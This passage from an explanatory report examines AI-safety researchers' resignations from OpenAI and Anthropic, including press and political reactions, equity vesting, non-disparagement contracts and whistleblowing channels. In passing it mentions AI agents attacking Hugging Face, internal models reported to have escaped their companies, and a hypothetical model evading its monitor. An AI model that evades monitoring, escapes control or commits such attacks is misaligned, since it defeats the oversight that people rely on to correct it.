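| Zoë Hitzig, February 2026 | Researcher, OpenAI | Incentives created by advertising | No, the advertising was already public | – |
| Caitlin Kalinowski, March 2026 | Head of robotics, OpenAI | Too little deliberation over a military agreement | No, the agreement was already public | – |
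| Joe Benton, August 2026 | Safety researcher, Anthropic | Too little investment in safety and too little disclosure | Cited incidents already public | METR |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher, Anthropic | Both companies are racing | No, but colleagues confirmed what staff believe | – |
| David Robinson, October 2026 | Led safety reports, OpenAI | A culture of trial and error | Yes, a delay after an alarm | – |

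Most of the researchers who resigned described a culture or a belief. Saunders said he resigned because he didn't want to work for "the Titanic of AI" (Tangermann, *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*). It is useful for the public to know how a member of the Superalignment team saw OpenAI after three years there, but nobody could use his comment to work out whether a particular model was unsafe. Adler, whose departure Fortune (2025) covered, likewise gave a judgement about where the AI race was heading.

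Such testimony is stronger when people in different jobs agree. Coxon, Benton and Robinson worked on pretraining, alignment and safety reports, and all thought that competition or haste was preventing enough care. They were not fully independent, since Benton had read Coxon's posts before writing his statement. They are also a selected group, because people who think their company is careful enough have no reason to resign over safety, and few of them write essays about staying. Hubinger and Marks stayed but shared many of the fears, so their views partly offset this selection.

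Leike's complaint shows how testimony can lead to firmer evidence. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported his departure in May 2024. His general remark about safety culture was a judgement that OpenAI could dispute indefinitely, but reporters could ask other people about his remark on computing power, and Kahn's sources later backed it up. Someone with access to OpenAI's logs could likewise check Robinson's figure of two and a half hours.

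Most of the other statements lack such details, which is only weak evidence that these people had nothing worse to report. Confidentiality agreements generally still bind employees after they leave, which may be why Benton relied on incidents that the companies or METR had already described. An outsider usually cannot tell whether a former employee knows of no specific failures or is not free to describe them.

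## How did the public and politicians receive the resignations?

The resignation statements with the best evidence did not get the biggest audiences. Leike's complaint about computing power was specific enough for reporters to check, and his resignation post drew 6.1 million views on X. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared this with Sharma's letter, which drew about 1 million views in its first 48 hours, and with Coxon's post, which passed 100 million within days although Coxon disclosed no document or unreported incident. According to paddo, Coxon's post had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times Leike's figure.

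X adds a view whenever it shows a post to someone who is logged in. One person can therefore count several times, and someone who scrolls past counts as much as someone who reads every word. People who shared the post to mock it also raised the number. The count leaves out people who heard about Coxon only from television or a newspaper. Lichtenberg mistakenly changes 100 million views to "over 100 million accounts", which would be a much larger audience.

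These problems are much too small to explain the gap between the posts. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) put Coxon's post at more than 115 million views the day after he wrote it, over 100 times what Sharma's letter got in two days. His warning also reached people who don't follow AI. Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026) reported that the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. A friend of Forlini's who covers the arts for a local news outlet asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". Gizmodo noted that Coxon had a Wikipedia article within a day.

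### How the press read Sharma's letter

Some outlets treated Sharma's letter as a warning. Digital Watch's *AI safety leader quits Anthropic with global risk warning* described "ethical strain" and "escalating global risks". Others found the letter funny. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mocked the letter's four footnotes, closing poem and citation of a book on "CosmoErotic Humanism", and suggested that Sharma should have let ChatGPT write it. Tech Brew (2026) called his and Hitzig's departures "loud quitting", and compared his plan to study poetry to Einstein's remark that he would have become a watchmaker if he had known about the atomic bomb.

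Sharma had not explained what went wrong at Anthropic, so alarmed writers could assume he was being discreet, while mocking writers could assume he had nothing to say. Readers also supplied their own explanations, including the launch of Claude Opus 4.6. Kara (2026), in *Resignation of Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic and the Future of AI Safety*, read the resignation as a sign of growing state pressure, especially from defence. PC Gamer wondered whether "his stocks just vested or something", meaning that he might have waited until he owned his promised shares.

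Kara's reading was the most informed of these, because Anthropic really was in a dispute with the Pentagon. Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline the day after Kara's analysis came out. But Kara's account of the pressure on Anthropic, though accurate, is not evidence of why one employee left. PC Gamer offered no evidence about the employee's shares.

PC Gamer also quoted an X user who joked that the AI safety resignation letter had become "a distinct literary genre". If readers had tired of the genre, Coxon's post seven months later should have done worse than Sharma's.

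### Why Coxon's post travelled further

Coxon was blunter than Sharma. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is over, a claim that needs no explanation. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who disputes the risk of extinction, argued on his blog Interconnects that fear attracts attention because it is the simplest story. But Hinton, who is far better known than Coxon, had already put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, so a frightening message alone does not explain the response to Coxon's resignation.

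Colleagues also publicly confirmed part of Coxon's message. Evan Hubinger replied the same night that "Jacob is correct here" and gave his own estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a line from his reply that many accounts left out: "I believe Anthropic is trying its best". That does not sound like agreement that the company was irresponsible. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) obscured this by reporting that Hubinger had confirmed Coxon's "allegations".

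Samuel Marks added that extinction or something similarly bad could happen "in the next few years". Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg described both as Anthropic safety researchers, but Benton had left the company about ten days before Coxon did. The public support therefore came from one former employee and two current ones, Hubinger and Marks, who risked annoying their employer by speaking.

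Their replies probably helped the story spread, because reporters could now quote Anthropic's head of alignment science as well as a 27-year-old who had just quit. The leaders of Leike's company, Altman and Brockman, had also replied to him publicly, but they had only thanked him and agreed that there was more to do.

Events over the summer had prepared people for the resignations. Forlini pointed out that the attack on Hugging Face gave them an example of AI agents doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* covered that attack alongside nationwide protests against data centres in July. Two days before Coxon posted, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had urged the industry to slow down. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reported that, on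 the day of Coxon's post, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and says the ground had dried out by September.

Lichtenberg puts more weight on data centres. When Hinton left Google, they were not yet a political issue. Three public opinion trackers found that opposition became a majority view in February and March 2026, about when Sharma resigned. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and at least 71% in two other polls opposed having one nearby. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter of the year.

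These figures show that many people already disliked what AI companies were doing near their homes. They are weaker evidence of why people shared a post on extinction, since someone can object to a higher electricity bill without worrying about superintelligence. Lichtenberg also has only a few resignations to compare, and much else changed between them.

Publicity also helped the post spread. Lambert reports that Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. He suspects that Coxon also asked advocacy groups to share the post, which Lambert considers normal practice. He doesn't think anyone involved expected it to spread so widely.

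None of this fully explains why Coxon's post spread so much further than Pachocki's appeal. Pachocki was far more senior and addressed the same public in the same week. Coxon had a resignation to report and used plainer words, but luck may also have played a large part.

### When repetition becomes evidence

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's theory of the "availability cascade" explains how early luck can have such large effects. People tend to judge a danger as more likely when examples of it come easily to mind. When someone expresses a fear publicly, others find it more plausible and repeat it to still more people, so the claim gains credibility without anyone adding evidence. As Lichtenberg stresses, the theory applies equally to true and false claims, so the size of Coxon's audience is not a reason to believe him over Hinton or Sharma.

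Lichtenberg also describes the related idea of an information cascade, in which copying other people is rational. Suppose each person has a private hint about whether something is dangerous, and each hint has a 60% chance of being right. If the first two people both announce that it is dangerous, a third should agree even if her own hint suggests otherwise, because two hints outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position. Even if millions of people end up agreeing, their agreement rests on only two hints, and two independent hints of this quality have a 16% chance of both being wrong.

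Most people who repeated Coxon's warning had no private information about Anthropic. Hubinger and Marks did, so their confirmation is stronger evidence than the warning's millions of views. They can reliably report what their colleagues fear, but it is harder to say whether those fears are justified, because colleagues who talk every day can pick up fears from one another. Lambert thinks this has partly happened. He considers Coxon sincere but says a "religious energy" inside the companies, especially Anthropic, distorts forecasts. He thinks the chance of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing, but that cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological risks deserve serious debate.

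### What the polls can show

Before Coxon said anything, many American voters already feared that AI would cause human extinction. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. In it, 27% thought AI would probably make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Nearly everyone who expected extinction ranked other issues higher.

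In a later survey, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it. The firm released this result on 9 September, less than a day after Coxon's post, so it very probably collected most or all of the answers before the post.

The two surveys asked different questions, so they cannot show a trend, and neither measured opinion after the post. To estimate Coxon's effect, a pollster would have to repeat one of them with the same wording. The most useful question to repeat is probably whether people rank AI as a top issue, since so many already thought it could kill them.

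### What politicians did

Within about two days Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had spent the past year trying to stop states from regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders wrote on X that he would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. His office had already announced the bill on 3 September, five days before Coxon's post, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

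Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that it would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill under their own names.

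President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight, and Republicans controlled Congress, so the bill had little chance. It was still a proposal in November, when Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The bill's definition is open to this objection, since current models already do better than people at some kinds of thinking.

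A narrower bill from senators of both parties looked more promising. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that they might introduce it the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far it should go. The senators were considering a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

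On 12 September, The News International credited Coxon with bringing Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune together behind a bill, and called Cruz a co-sponsor. The senators were still arguing over what to introduce. Coxon may have added some urgency to their talks, but they did not produce a bill that month. The three bills to block dangerous models that Hashim and colleagues described in December had not become law either.

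British politicians had also started to act before Coxon did. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had promised in a PoliticsHome article to table a ban on developing superintelligence in September. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported on 7 September that he would propose it the next day, and he did so a few hours before Coxon posted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, which would create new criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a global ban.

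On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government refused. Bills of this kind very rarely become law without government support. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for a multinational treaty instead.

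There is direct evidence that the warnings changed some smaller decisions. The Green Party was already drafting a plan to regulate AI and brought the announcement forward because of the warnings, according to a Sky News report carried by Radio Royal. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, cited Coxon's resignation and warnings from Amodei and Altman when he called the AI Security Institute to give evidence. The committee also invited Coxon, according to *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* (Koopman, 2026). Byrne said he didn't think the UK had safeguards to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Parliament then summoned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to a hearing on AI safety, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow* (Koopman, 2026).

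By December the British government had chosen diplomacy. In a written answer of 3 December, UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a minister said that Burnham had called for international agreement on four "guardrails" and would put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain led the G20 group of large economies. The minister did not propose a domestic ban.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics think that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products to make them seem powerful. They argue, in Axios's summary, that frightening claims could raise a company's valuation and invite regulation that only the dominant companies could easily handle. The suspicion predates Coxon. In June, West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy* (2026) cited the computer scientist Cal Newport's suggestion that Anthropic deserved a Nobel Prize in marketing.

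Coxon answered that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation because he had left Anthropic before any of his shares vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had accused that company of irresponsibility as well. His answer does not apply to Hubinger and Marks, who still worked at Anthropic as it prepared to go public. A better reply for current employees is that some of them have endorsed the Sanders bill. A company would be very unlikely to advertise its products through a proposal to pause their development and imprison violators.

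The investor Azeem Azhar wrote that if Anthropic really believed in the danger, it should list the risk in the document it files before selling shares to the public. Companies can face penalties for misleading investors, so a filing is a more serious statement than a post on X. But lawyers tend to list even remote risks, so including extinction would prove fairly little, though leaving it out would be harder to explain.

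Sincerity doesn't make the warnings correct. Axios reporters had found dozens of insiders "increasingly spooked". Axios thought it would be reckless to ignore them, but also called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

### Warnings without a remedy

Forlini wanted Coxon to name a project to stop, a law for Congress to pass or a decision that executives had got wrong. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that this would lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News argued that Coxon was not blowing the whistle, because the public already knew everything he had revealed.

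Krietzberg is largely right, and Coxon's own account supports him. Coxon, who had been at Anthropic for only four months, told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He was worried about what would come next, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Someone who predicts that a company will cut corners cannot yet have internal emails showing it, so the missing evidence does not show that he was wrong. But without that evidence, his statement that neither company "is acting responsibly" looks too strong, at least for Anthropic.

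Coxon's vagueness about remedies is easier to defend. He was mainly addressing other researchers, and he asked them to "call for different conditions" instead of putting their heads down. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further a month later and urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. Forlini herself conceded that a post with few details might encourage other insiders to speak, because they would feel less pressure to prove everything first. A person can also notice a danger without knowing how to remove it, and Benton soon made the kind of specific proposals Coxon had left out.

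### Do people who built AI have standing to condemn it?

Sharma and Coxon had both earned a living from the technology they warned about. The armageddonprose blogger wrote in *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns* that departing researchers want "cheap brownie points" for their morals. He complained that they help create a monster, then neither explain the danger in any detail nor take any personal risk to fight it.

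This is a reasonable objection to admiring the people who resigned, but a weak reason to disbelieve them. Whether a model could escape human control does not depend on who was paid to train it. The people who know most about unreleased models nearly all helped build them, so if the public disregarded them, it would have only the companies' official accounts.

A speaker's past involvement still affects how far listeners should trust his motives. A researcher who condemns the company only after his shares have vested has made money from the work and risks less by criticising it. Coxon did not wait for his shares to vest, and even Forlini counted that in his favour.

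## What does it cost a researcher to leave or speak out?

Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months. He told Axios that employees must stay six months before their first shares vest, so two more months would have made him a shareholder shortly before the company's record stock market listing.

AI companies pay researchers partly in salary and partly in shares, or rights to shares, that vest (become the researcher's own) gradually, typically over about four years. Many companies also set a "cliff", a minimum period before anything vests, after which all the shares accrued so far vest together. A cliff prevents someone who stays only a few weeks from keeping any shares, but it also makes resigning early expensive.

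Suppose a company grants a new researcher 48,000 shares worth $100 each, which vest at 1,000 a month over four years with a six-month cliff. If she resigns after four months, she gets nothing. If she stays two more, she gets 6,000 shares worth $600,000, of which $400,000 is for work she had already done. She thus gets $300,000 in shares for each of those two months, on top of her salary, which is three times the usual rate. By resigning she also gives up the other 42,000 shares, but she would have earned those for work she will no longer do, and her next employer may pay as much. After the cliff, a badly timed resignation costs her at most one month's shares, or $100,000.

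Companies can change these terms. OpenAI ended its vesting restriction for new hires in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025). It was competing for staff and probably wasn't trying to make resignations easier, but new employees who are alarmed by what they see there now have less reason to delay resigning.

Vested shares can still tie an employee to a private company, because staff can usually sell them only when the company arranges a sale. Some staff hold options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and employees who leave often have just 90 days to use them. They may have to pay for the shares, and perhaps pay tax on them, before they can sell any.

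### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. They were priced at $83 and closed that day at $97.17 (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). At the offer price, the shares tied to employees' options and restricted stock units (promises of shares once certain conditions are met) were worth $232.5 billion, an average of $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion*).

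Few employees probably have a stake close to that average, because the earliest ones hold far more than the rest. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 hold more than $100 million. If that is right, the median employee has about $10 million, which is still enough for most people never to need another salary.

Anthropic's current and former staff cannot yet sell all their shares. On the first day of trading, a group made up mainly of these staff could sell up to 316 million shares, and no more than 10% of its restricted holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists further releases on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, and a much larger one after the annual results. The price had already fallen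 to $88.30 by the close on the second day. A researcher who publishes a warning in December therefore risks lowering the value of shares she cannot yet sell.

Once these restrictions end, Anthropic will no longer control when its former staff can sell. The listing will probably make it easier for long-serving employees to leave, since they can sell their vested shares for cash. It may make leaving harder for recent hires, who can now check the value of their unvested shares every day. Staff at a listed company also cannot legally trade on inside information, which could include a serious undisclosed safety failure.

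### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI used its control over vested equity to keep former employees quiet. It paid staff partly in "profit participation units", which worked much like shares. When they joined, staff signed paperwork under which their units, even vested ones, would be "cancelled and reduced to zero" unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024) reproduces the clause.

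A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past events. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who broke the story, found that nobody she spoke to at OpenAI had given the line about the release much thought. When they quit, they received a long contract that also contained a non-disparagement agreement. Piper wrote, in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog, that the agreement forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives and that even acknowledging its existence violated it. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the sales where they could exchange their units for cash.

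Breaking the contract could in theory cost the signer more than the units. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, posted on the forum LessWrong soon after the disclosure, quotes a clause making the signer liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur". Business Insider reported that leaked papers showed OpenAI had given some departing employees only seven days to sign.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he had nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake. Mowshowitz puts this at 85% of Kokotajlo's family's net worth. A person close to OpenAI told Piper that they knew of no one who had refused before him.

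Piper's first article appeared on 17 May, the day Jan Leike explained his resignation. Altman replied the next day that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He said OpenAI had never taken any back and had already been correcting its exit papers for about a month. He wrote that he was embarrassed by the provision and "did not know this was happening".

Vox then published documents that made this harder to believe. In April 2023, Altman had signed incorporation papers that gave the company handling OpenAI's equity very broad powers over the units. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter telling departing employees that they had to sign a release to keep their vested units. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the failure to catch it sooner was "on me", according to the Vox article as quoted by the blogger Hasnain.

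Executives sign many documents they have not read closely, so the signatures don't prove that Altman knew. But OpenAI had used the threat for about five years, and somebody there must have understood it. The company's defence that it never cancelled anyone's units is also weak, because a company never has to carry out a threat if nearly everyone signs because of it.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, unless the obligation was mutual. "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now", a spokesperson said in a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept the money he risked.

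It is unclear how many people stayed silent because of the contract. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered most past employees. The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but at the time only five had publicly confirmed their release. One former employee commented there that they had asked OpenAI for permission before saying anything, because the contract still seemed to forbid mentioning it. Others may have had no criticism to make, but outsiders can't tell who they are when the agreement is secret.

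### What Anthropic admitted, and what is in force now

Piper reported that other leading AI companies did not threaten vested shares in this way, but Anthropic had used milder agreements. In mid-2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had put non-disparagement terms into its severance agreements by default, and into some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that this conflicted with the company's mission, that it had begun removing the terms in June, and that anyone who had signed was free to say so.

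A former employee described one of these agreements in an online discussion started by the researcher Neel Nanda. The employee had left in 2022 after six months, with no shares to lose, and signed in return for a cash payment. "In hindsight I undervalued my ability to speak freely", the person wrote. Anthropic released the employee from the agreement on request. The offer was much fairer than OpenAI's, because the employee could refuse it and still keep everything already earned, but it still bought silence from a former employee of a company whose conduct matters to the public.

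In October 2024 Anthropic added a promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy that any non-disparagement clause it offered would leave people free to raise safety concerns publicly and to disclose that the clause existed. This goes further than OpenAI's reversal, which removed a standard clause without saying what future negotiated clauses could cover.

Neither company's 2024 reversal ended mutual non-disparagement agreements, in which the company and the employee each promise not to criticise the other. These are probably most common when someone senior leaves after a dispute and has the standing to negotiate. Senior people often know the most about how executives made decisions, so the exception may be important even if it covers few people. Ordinary confidentiality agreements also remain in force at AI companies.

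### Why giving up money makes a warning more credible

Kokotajlo risked money he had already earned, and Coxon gave up shares he would have owned two months later. Both choices are evidence of sincerity, because someone who only wanted attention would be less willing to lose money for it. Suppose a reader thinks a critic is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and that a sincere critic is eight times as likely as an insincere one to give up the shares. Learning that the critic gave them up should raise the reader's estimate of the chance of sincerity from 50% to about 89%.

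Giving up shares shows what a critic believes, but the belief could still be wrong. A researcher who had badly misjudged how fast AI was improving would give up the same shares as one who had judged it correctly. Someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years also has less use for shares that vest over four years, so the sacrifice may feel smaller than it looks to others.

The proportion of a person's wealth at risk matters more than the amount. Coxon kept his OpenAI shares, while Kokotajlo risked most of what his family owned. Axios noted that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had mostly worked for years, and that their equity had presumably vested before they left.

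Kokotajlo's refusal also helped establish facts that did not depend on his sincerity, since anyone could read the exit papers once Vox had published them.

### Confidentiality and lost access

A researcher who leaves loses access to unreleased models, internal test results and the colleagues who discuss them. What the researcher already knows quickly goes out of date. Someone who left OpenAI in August 2026 could not have tested the final version of GPT-6.1 Astra, and would have learned about its failings from the press.

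A researcher who leaves also cannot freely share what she knows. In June 2024 Kokotajlo was among 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed a letter asking for a right to warn the public. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that his only specific complaint in the accompanying news article was about Microsoft, which he said had tested a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper approval. It suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges seemed so thin. Microsoft denied the claim but admitted about a week later that it was true.

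Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and went on to lead METR, appears to have written a long comment under the LessWrong post saying that confidentiality is a bigger reason for silence than non-disparagement. Confidentiality already covers non-public information, so non-disparagement terms add a restriction only when the critic relies on public information. She had signed OpenAI's release and did not remember fear of a financial penalty affecting her decisions. She did want companies to trust her with secrets, since evaluators need that trust to do their job.

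### Visas and rivals

For a foreign researcher, resigning may also mean leaving the country. Many skilled workers in the United States hold H-1B visas, which depend on an employer's sponsorship. When the job ends, the worker ordinarily has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave. A researcher who has publicly criticized a company has to find an employer who does not mind the publicity within that time. A researcher waiting for permanent residence through an employer may lose even more, since a new employer might have to restart part of the application.

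Rules on joining a competitor depend heavily on where the researcher works. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce agreements that stop people from working for a rival. British law allows some of these agreements, and press reports in 2025 said Google DeepMind was paying researchers in London not to take competing jobs for up to a year. Even with pay, a year is a long time to be away from frontier research.

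### Friends, funders and conscience

Leike called leaving OpenAI "one of the hardest things I have ever done" and wrote that he loved his team. Criticizing a former employer can also hurt colleagues who stay. The comment apparently by Barnes describes informal powers that AI companies have over former staff, such as being less keen to collaborate with them on research or making life harder for their friends who still work there. A researcher may be willing to risk losing collaborations but not to risk harming her friends.

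These informal pressures extend to outside organisations. In November 2026 a group of critics signed a statement accusing Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to gain power. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Dan Hendrycks, one of the signatories, said numerous safety groups agreed in private but felt they could not sign without risking relationships or future funding. He did not name the groups, so his claim is hard to check. But the incentive to stay quiet is real and probably growing. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*), and AI safety groups are obvious candidates to receive some of it. Someone who leaves Anthropic for a non-profit may find that her new salary also depends on Anthropic's success.

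Staying can also be hard on researchers. In a letter to his former colleagues that month, Sharma recalled that staff at Anthropic used to describe themselves as "underwater" and "constantly sprinting". He argued that people in that state cannot reason clearly, and that how they build the technology affects what they build. He named no particular failure in this letter or in his resignation letter.

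### What happens to people afterwards

Studies of whistleblowers in other industries suggest that researchers have reason to fear speaking out. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the named employees who had exposed a fraud, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly.

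For a 2010 study, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had helped the US government bring fraud cases against drug companies. Of the 22 who had worked for the companies, 18 had first tried to fix the problem internally. Half of the 26 reported stress-related health problems, although the government had won a settlement in every case and the typical reward was about $3 million.

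Both studies looked at people whose cases became public, which are probably the most bitter disputes. A 2010 survey of about 42,000 federal employees by the US Merit Systems Protection Board avoided some of this selection. About a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had experienced reprisals or threats, far fewer than 82%. Government workers also have more job security, so selection probably explains only part of the difference.

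Unlike most of these whistleblowers, AI researchers who resign usually choose when to leave, rarely accuse anyone of a crime, and have skills that other employers badly want. Many have found good jobs quickly, as Leike did at Anthropic and Benton at METR, though Sharma left the field. According to the LessWrong post, by mid-2024 former OpenAI staff held senior roles at the British and American government AI safety institutes and at Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator.

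Joining or founding a rival has paid best. According to Fortune (2025), Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 and criticised how Altman ran it. Cameron now puts the fortune of each at more than $20 billion. Leaving also does not always end a researcher's ties to the old employer. Paul Christiano left OpenAI, led safety work at the US institute, and later joined the board of OpenAI's parent foundation.

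These well-known people are not a fair sample of everyone who left. The LessWrong post's list was incomplete and included only people its compilers could find, which favours those with prominent jobs. A junior engineer who resigned over safety, could not explain why to interviewers and ended up in a worse job would probably not appear on it. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's August 2024 estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on long-term AI risks had left within several months. Only a few of them explained their reasons in public, and nobody has published a study of how the rest fared.

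## How can staff raise safety concerns, and when does a company call it a leak?

A researcher can raise a safety concern without resigning. If she finds that a model can evade its monitor, she could tell her manager, the company's safety committee, an anonymous reporting line, the board, an outside evaluator, a regulator or a journalist. These are listed roughly from closest to her team to furthest away. More distant listeners depend less on whoever made the decision that worries her, but they also know less about the system, so she may have to show them confidential material to make her point. At some point on this list, the company will call what she does a leak. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026 in a dispute partly about where that point is.

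### From the manager to the press

Staff can raise a safety concern with their manager, who already knows the project and can sometimes fix the problem the same day. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) recommends ordinary discussion for most safety concerns because judging them takes a lot of context. This is a sensible default, but the manager may also have a launch date to meet.

If discussion fails, an OpenAI employee can go to Compliance, the team that checks whether the company follows the law and its own rules. Compliance consults experts and may pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It may also conclude that the right people have already made the decision. OpenAI says the process aims to find out whether "the right decision makers" had enough information, and is not a formal investigation. It may therefore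 do little to help an employee who thinks well-informed executives made a reckless choice.

Staff can also reach Compliance anonymously through the Integrity Line, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024. Compliance can write back without learning who sent the report, and OpenAI promises that it has no access to metadata that would identify the person. But the content of a report can still narrow down who sent it, for example if only eight people knew about the test result it describes.

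Outside evaluators understand the technology and do not work for the company's executives, but they usually can't order a company to do anything, and they see internal material only if the company agrees. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises AI company insiders, runs a service called Third Opinion, through which staff can put anonymous questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. This could help staff find out whether a worry is reasonable, but probably not if the expert would need to see internal logs to understand it.

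A regulator may have legal powers that an evaluator lacks. Under OpenAI's policy, staff may report to any government body authorised to receive reports, including Congress and California's attorney general, without telling the company first. Journalists can reach the public, but staff who go to them lose control over what the journalists publish.

OpenAI's policy lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct. Its EU appendix recognises exceptions under EU law, for example when there is an imminent danger to the public or when an earlier report did not lead to appropriate action in time. An OpenAI engineer in Dublin therefore has some written protection for going to the press that a colleague in San Francisco does not have under the policy.

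OpenAI's policy is clear about governments, fairly clear about journalists, and much less clear about evaluators. Even if OpenAI has authorised an employee to talk to an evaluator, the policy does not explain how to tell which details the authorisation covers.

### What the companies promise their staff

OpenAI was the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, a few months after the scandal over its exit papers. In January 2026 it replaced the three-page original with a 13-page version. The new policy applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. In the EU it also protects former employees and job applicants. Staff can report misconduct or "AI safety concerns", which include weak testing, inadequate safeguards and breaches of the *Preparedness Framework*.

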